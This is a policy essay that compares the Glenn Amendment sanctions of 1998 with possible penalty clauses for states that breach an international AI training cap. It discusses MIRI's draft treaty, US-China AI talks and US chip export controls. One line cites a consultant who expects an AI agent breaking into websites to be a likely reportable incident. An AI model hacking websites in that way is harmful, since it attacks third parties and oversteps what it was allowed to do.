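There is little evidence that lifting the sanctions encouraged other countries to seek nuclear weapons. No leader of a third country is known to have cited the waivers as a reason for starting a weapons programme, and no rush of new programmes was visible after 2001. North Korea is the only country to have tested since then, and its programme was already well advanced before the waivers. Miller's statistics cannot show whether the waivers had this effect, because the data end in 2000, the year before Bush removed the remaining nuclear sanctions.

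Few other countries could have counted on similar sanctions relief. India was a large democracy that the United States wanted as a partner against China, and Pakistan bordered Afghanistan. North Korea had no such value and has remained under sanctions in the two decades since its first test. A government that studied all three cases would have learned that relief depends on how useful a country is to the United States, and that lesson would encourage only those that expected to be useful.

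Pakistan is the only country whose behaviour suggests that it learned from earlier relief. Coe, in Saunders and colleagues, reviews Miller's finding that aid failed to stop the Pakistani programme. He argues that Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped, so the aid gave it no reason to stop. Talbott's offers in 1998 and 1999 had the same problem.

Miller has since worried more about the opposite mistake of continuing to punish countries that did limit their programmes. He gives several examples in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions until the 2003 invasion. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while Iran was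 still complying. Miller wants countries to receive quick and substantial relief once they make a deal, and he suggests export credits as one way to provide it.

India and Pakistan received relief without limiting their arsenals, while Iraq and Libya gave up their programmes and were attacked. The lesson of Iraq and Libya is probably the more dangerous, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to stop, whereas one that hopes for early relief still has to survive the penalty first. In all four cases, though, nuclear conduct did little to determine how the United States treated the country.

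Any future increase in weapons programmes will be hard to trace to the events of 1998. SIPRI describes growing debate about nuclear weapons in countries in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East that do not have them, and strained relations between the United States and its allies. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States, as these allies do. If they come to rely less on American protection and trade, Washington will have less to withdraw from them, however firmly it enforces its sanctions.

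## Penalties for a state that breaks an AI restraint

By late November 2026 the United States and China, which lead the development of advanced AI, had agreed to discuss its risks but had not agreed to limit it. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit it and penalize states that break them. The Glenn Amendment's history suggests which pressures such penalties would face, and some of those pressures already affect American controls on AI chip exports to China.

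### What the United States and China have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

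Washington and Beijing still have to settle what they will report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to disclose serious failures. They would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger.

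The closest thing to a restraint came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Neither version limits how powerful a model either country may build or includes a penalty.

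Trump and six American technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. It places no obligation on any other state. Three days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

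### Enforcement in the published proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. After members of Congress and others asked it for legislative proposals, MIRI's technical governance team wrote a preliminary text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer agreement with commentary.

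It bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. That is about a third of what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. Article II presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a government could not excuse one by claiming an innocent purpose. The Glenn Amendment likewise applied to any nuclear explosion, whatever the motive.

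| | Glenn Amendment, May 1998 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear-weapon state, among other acts | Training above 10^24 operations, among other breaches |
| Who decides | The US President | A council of the United States and China, by consensus, for inspections and general policy |
| Penalty | Seven fixed sanctions | Diplomacy and economic sanctions, rising to the disruption of AI projects |
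| Exemptions | From the sanctions: humanitarian aid and some food sales | From the cap: uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless a council member objects |
| How it ends | Congress has to change the law | The agreement lasts until the danger has passed, possibly for decades |

The council is the weak point because a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site at 24 hours' notice, needs the consent of every member. As the article stands, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and giving both everything the agreement's technical body learns. Each would probably find out about a large breach by the other, but could not order an inspection to prove it.

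The penalties are also optional, since Scher and colleagues write that members "can employ" them. They go much further than any sanction of 1998. According to the commentary, keeping chips in declared data centres would make it easier to disable them if a member persisted in violations. Members commit to a dispute process before anyone resorts to such "protective actions".

The penalty for countries that stay outside the agreement is closer to automatic. Article I allows only members to own AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, so a state loses access by not joining. This addresses the problem of India and Pakistan, which Scher and colleagues name among the states that acquired nuclear weapons without having signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

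The draft focuses more on preventing withdrawal than on punishing it. Members may sell each other chipmaking equipment only after the council has considered the risk that the buyer will divert it or withdraw. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect a secret project may one day consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no penalty for breach, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention is the better model for enforcement because its Article XII lets member states suspend a violator's rights until it complies again. The Glenn Amendment included no such condition for ending its sanctions.

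### How Washington loosened its chip controls

An AI agreement would probably punish a breach by withholding AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it did so to limit Chinese military and AI development, and China had made no promise about AI that it could break. The controls are therefore evidence of how long a government will keep up a costly technology restriction, but not of how states respond to a breach.

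In April 2025 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal would keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. About $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue the year before, around 13 percent, had come from China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales there (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

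Diplomacy undid another restriction even faster, after about a month. In late September 2025 Washington extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and in October China put sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need. At the end of October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reported.

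Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger concession, because it is much more capable than the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that he had agreed with Xi to allow its sale. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, and the government was to receive 25 percent of the sales (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)). The rule's safeguards included a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and testing by independent laboratories in the United States before shipment (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

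The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

This time China held back. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing had advised the companies against buying (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing let in the first chips, case by case, and made the companies keep most of their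 allowance outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

American policy changed again in November 2026. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The next day Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). China threatened countermeasures. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The Shenzhen summit three days later settled none of the disputes over chips.

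Company revenue, the government's share of it and the need for Chinese minerals each helped to loosen these controls within months. The ban on Nvidia's two most advanced generations of chips has lasted, but Trump has suggested he may allow sales of the older one, Blackwell, in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken it.

Beijing's reluctance matters for any penalty that relies on withholding chips. Pakistan wanted American wheat credit in 1998, but a state that has decided to build its own chip industry loses less when other countries stop supplying it, and has little reason to make concessions to restore the supply.

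### Proving a breach of a training cap

Suppose a group of states, including the United States and China, adopts the 10^24 cap with a penalty modelled on the Glenn Amendment. Once the agreement's technical body finds that a member has exceeded the cap, every other member must stop sending it AI chips and chipmaking equipment within 30 days and cut off its access to foreign data centres. The penalty has no waiver and no end date.

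Penalties for breaking an AI restraint would first require detecting the breach, which would be difficult. In May 1998 both governments announced their tests, and seismographs recorded the largest explosions. A secret training run leaves far less evidence. Satellite images and power consumption can reveal a large data centre but not what it computes, and companies use the same chips to train new models and to run old ones.

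The table below extends an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach the cap. It assumes that larger clusters work just as efficiently. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|
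| 16 | 2 years | Probably hard |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A state could break the cap in under two weeks with 1,000 chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. Other governments might not know the cluster existed.

A better clause would attach the penalty to acts that leave evidence. The MIRI draft already requires members to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, report runs above 10^22 operations in advance and open suspected sites to inspectors. The clause could treat an undeclared cluster or a refused inspection as a breach of the cap. But governments would be reluctant to impose the full penalty for a late form, so minor faults would need a smaller one, and somebody would have to judge which faults were minor.

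The clause also has to take the decision on whether a state broke the restraint away from governments that would rather not find a violation. American officials had ample intelligence on Pakistan's nuclear programme when Reagan and Bush signed the certificates of 1986 to 1989. World Trade Organization members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, and the same rule would stop an offender from blocking a finding. But in a council of two, it would also let either country convict the other by accusing it, so an independent panel should make the finding.

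### Exporters, weak economies and reluctant partners

Chipmakers would ask for exemptions, as wheat farmers did in July 1998, but governments may find the chipmakers easier to refuse at present. China supplied only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, yet total revenue had doubled in a year. Nvidia loses little by giving up one market when demand elsewhere is that strong, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard for access to China.

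If the clause covers only chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access, farmers and most manufacturers have no reason to oppose it. Narrowing the 1998 sanctions weakened them, because wheat credit and export finance had nothing to do with building bombs. A narrow ban on chips could still hurt, because chips are the main thing a state needs to break the cap again. The clause should also forbid governments from taking a share of exempted sales, since shares of 15 and 25 percent gave the American government a financial interest in approving exports to China.

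Washington eased its position on IMF loans to Pakistan in July 1998 because it feared an economic collapse. A ban on new AI chips is less likely to cause one, because a country's existing chips would keep working and the penalty clause could leave international loans alone. Cutting off remote access would be more dangerous where hospitals or banks depend on AI models in foreign data centres, and other members would come under pressure to restore it within days. The clause could let the offender keep running existing models in data centres open to inspectors, while barring it from training new ones. Inspectors would then have regular access that they might otherwise struggle to get.

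Officials might still worry that an isolated government would take greater risks with any AI systems it had trained. Drafters cannot remove that worry, but they can write the penalty so that an emergency channel, like the one the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, stays open throughout.

Cutting off a state's supply of AI chips would require far fewer partners than the 1998 sanctions did, when even a united G7 held less than half the votes in the World Bank. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. It probably couldn't join a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest something similar for chips.

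A sanctioned state would still find ways around the clause through countries with less at stake. A recent study found numerical patterns in Chinese AI models that suggest their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which they could not legally buy. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which shows how widely a government has to apply its controls to close off remote access. An AI agreement should cover resale and remote use from the start.

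The AI agreement should also change the effect of an abstention. During the lending freeze of 1998 to 2000, India got a loan unless members with enough votes opposed it, so every government that abstained helped India. If lifting the chip ban required enough members to vote in favor, every government that abstained would help keep the ban in place.

### When Washington needs the offender

President Bush's waivers of the sanctions on 22 September 2001 had no conditions and no time limit. A better clause for an AI restraint could allow waivers only for named items and only for a year at a time, on condition that the offending state stops the training run, admits inspectors and destroys the model. A state cannot undo a nuclear test, but it can halt a training run partway or delete the finished model. It could also keep a hidden copy, and inspectors would find that very hard to rule out.

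The clause might go further and exclude chips from any waiver. A government that suddenly needed the offender's help would then have to offer something else, such as money, debt relief or trade concessions. Pakistan received money and debt relief in 2001, but not trade concessions. It might well have cooperated without permanent relief from the nuclear laws, since Musharraf announced his decision three days before Bush signed the waiver.

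A stronger offender could insist on chips, and could itself give other states a reason to bargain. In October 2025, China's controls on rare earths gave Washington an immediate reason to bargain, so China did not have to wait for a war. China has also suspended a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Members could reduce this pressure more by agreeing in advance to share stocks of such minerals than by any wording in the penalty clause.

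### A gain that grows during the penalty

India and Pakistan gained prestige and some technical data from their tests, but neither made the sanctions easier to bear over time. An illegal AI model might make a penalty easier to bear. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI can automate AI research, it could produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. A state that reached that stage could pull further ahead for as long as the penalty lasted, and might soon need the countries imposing it less.

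A ban on new chips works slowly because it doesn't affect the chips the offender already has. A penalty that took years to hurt, as the lending freeze on India would have, might take effect only after the AI race was over. This is the best argument for the MIRI draft's harsher measures, including disabling data centres, but they carry a risk of war that no sanction in 1998 did. A clause could instead begin with the full ban on new chips, add further measures every month and offer generous relief to a state that stops within the first few weeks. Such relief would encourage some states to risk a violation, but a state that stops early gains much less than one that finishes.

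The cap on computation would also become less effective over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^24 model with 10^22 operations in a little over four years. The draft allows anyone to do a run of that size without permission, and sixteen chips could finish it in a week. The drafters therefore also restrict research, and let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. A law with a fixed limit on computation would need constant amendment, whereas the Glenn Amendment's threshold of one pound of TNT never went out of date.

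### If the offender is the United States or China

The Glenn Amendment was designed for the United States to penalize other countries. But the two states most able to exceed an AI training cap, the United States and China, are also the initial members of the council that would govern the cap under the MIRI draft.

If China broke the cap, the United States could withhold chips, although China has been working to do without them. If the United States broke it, China could withhold minerals, but an automatic ban on American chip exports would not work as a penalty. Smaller members would have to act against the country that designs most of the chips and protects many of those members militarily. An agreement can remove an accused state's vote and assign the penalty to everyone else, but it cannot give the others enough economic power to impose a penalty that Washington or Beijing would fear.

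The usual remedy between equals is to release the other side from its promise, so if one superpower trained an illegal model, the other could do the same. This threat doesn't require a panel or the consent of exporters, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was supposed to stop.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understand this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". If that is right and states are rational, a treaty would hardly need penalties. But American and Chinese leaders would both have to believe that winning the race would be worse than not running it. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he does not, since he gave the American lead as a reason to keep going. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council quoted by VOA, thinks that China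 is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. As long as both governments expect to gain from racing, fear of conflict is a weak substitute for penalties.

### Whether any clause can bind a government

Sceptics can object that this drafting makes little difference, because a government that needs the offender will find a way round whatever it has signed. Congress took away the President's waiver in 1981 and gave him a new one in 1998. When the coup and debt laws still blocked aid to Pakistan in the autumn of 2001, Congress removed them in about a month. A treaty is no harder to escape, since a state can withdraw from it, ignore it or deny a breach. The chip controls of 2025 were weaker still, because officials could suspend them without asking Congress.

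The objection is right about an acute need and a determined government, but less convincing about the ordinary pressures that weakened the sanctions before September 2001. No emergency forced Congress to exempt wheat or the World Bank's members to resume lending, and different rules on exemptions and voting could have made both decisions harder. Congress left the bans on arms and sensitive technology out of the October 1998 waiver, and those bans lasted almost three more years.

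The way a sanctions law is drafted can also decide what happens after the emergency. If Bush's 2001 waiver had expired every year, he would have had to renew it publicly in 2004, a few months after A. Q. Khan's confession. He would probably have done so, just as Reagan signed the yearly certificates while the Soviet army was in Afghanistan. But by October 1990 Washington needed Pakistan less, and the President did not sign that year's certificate.
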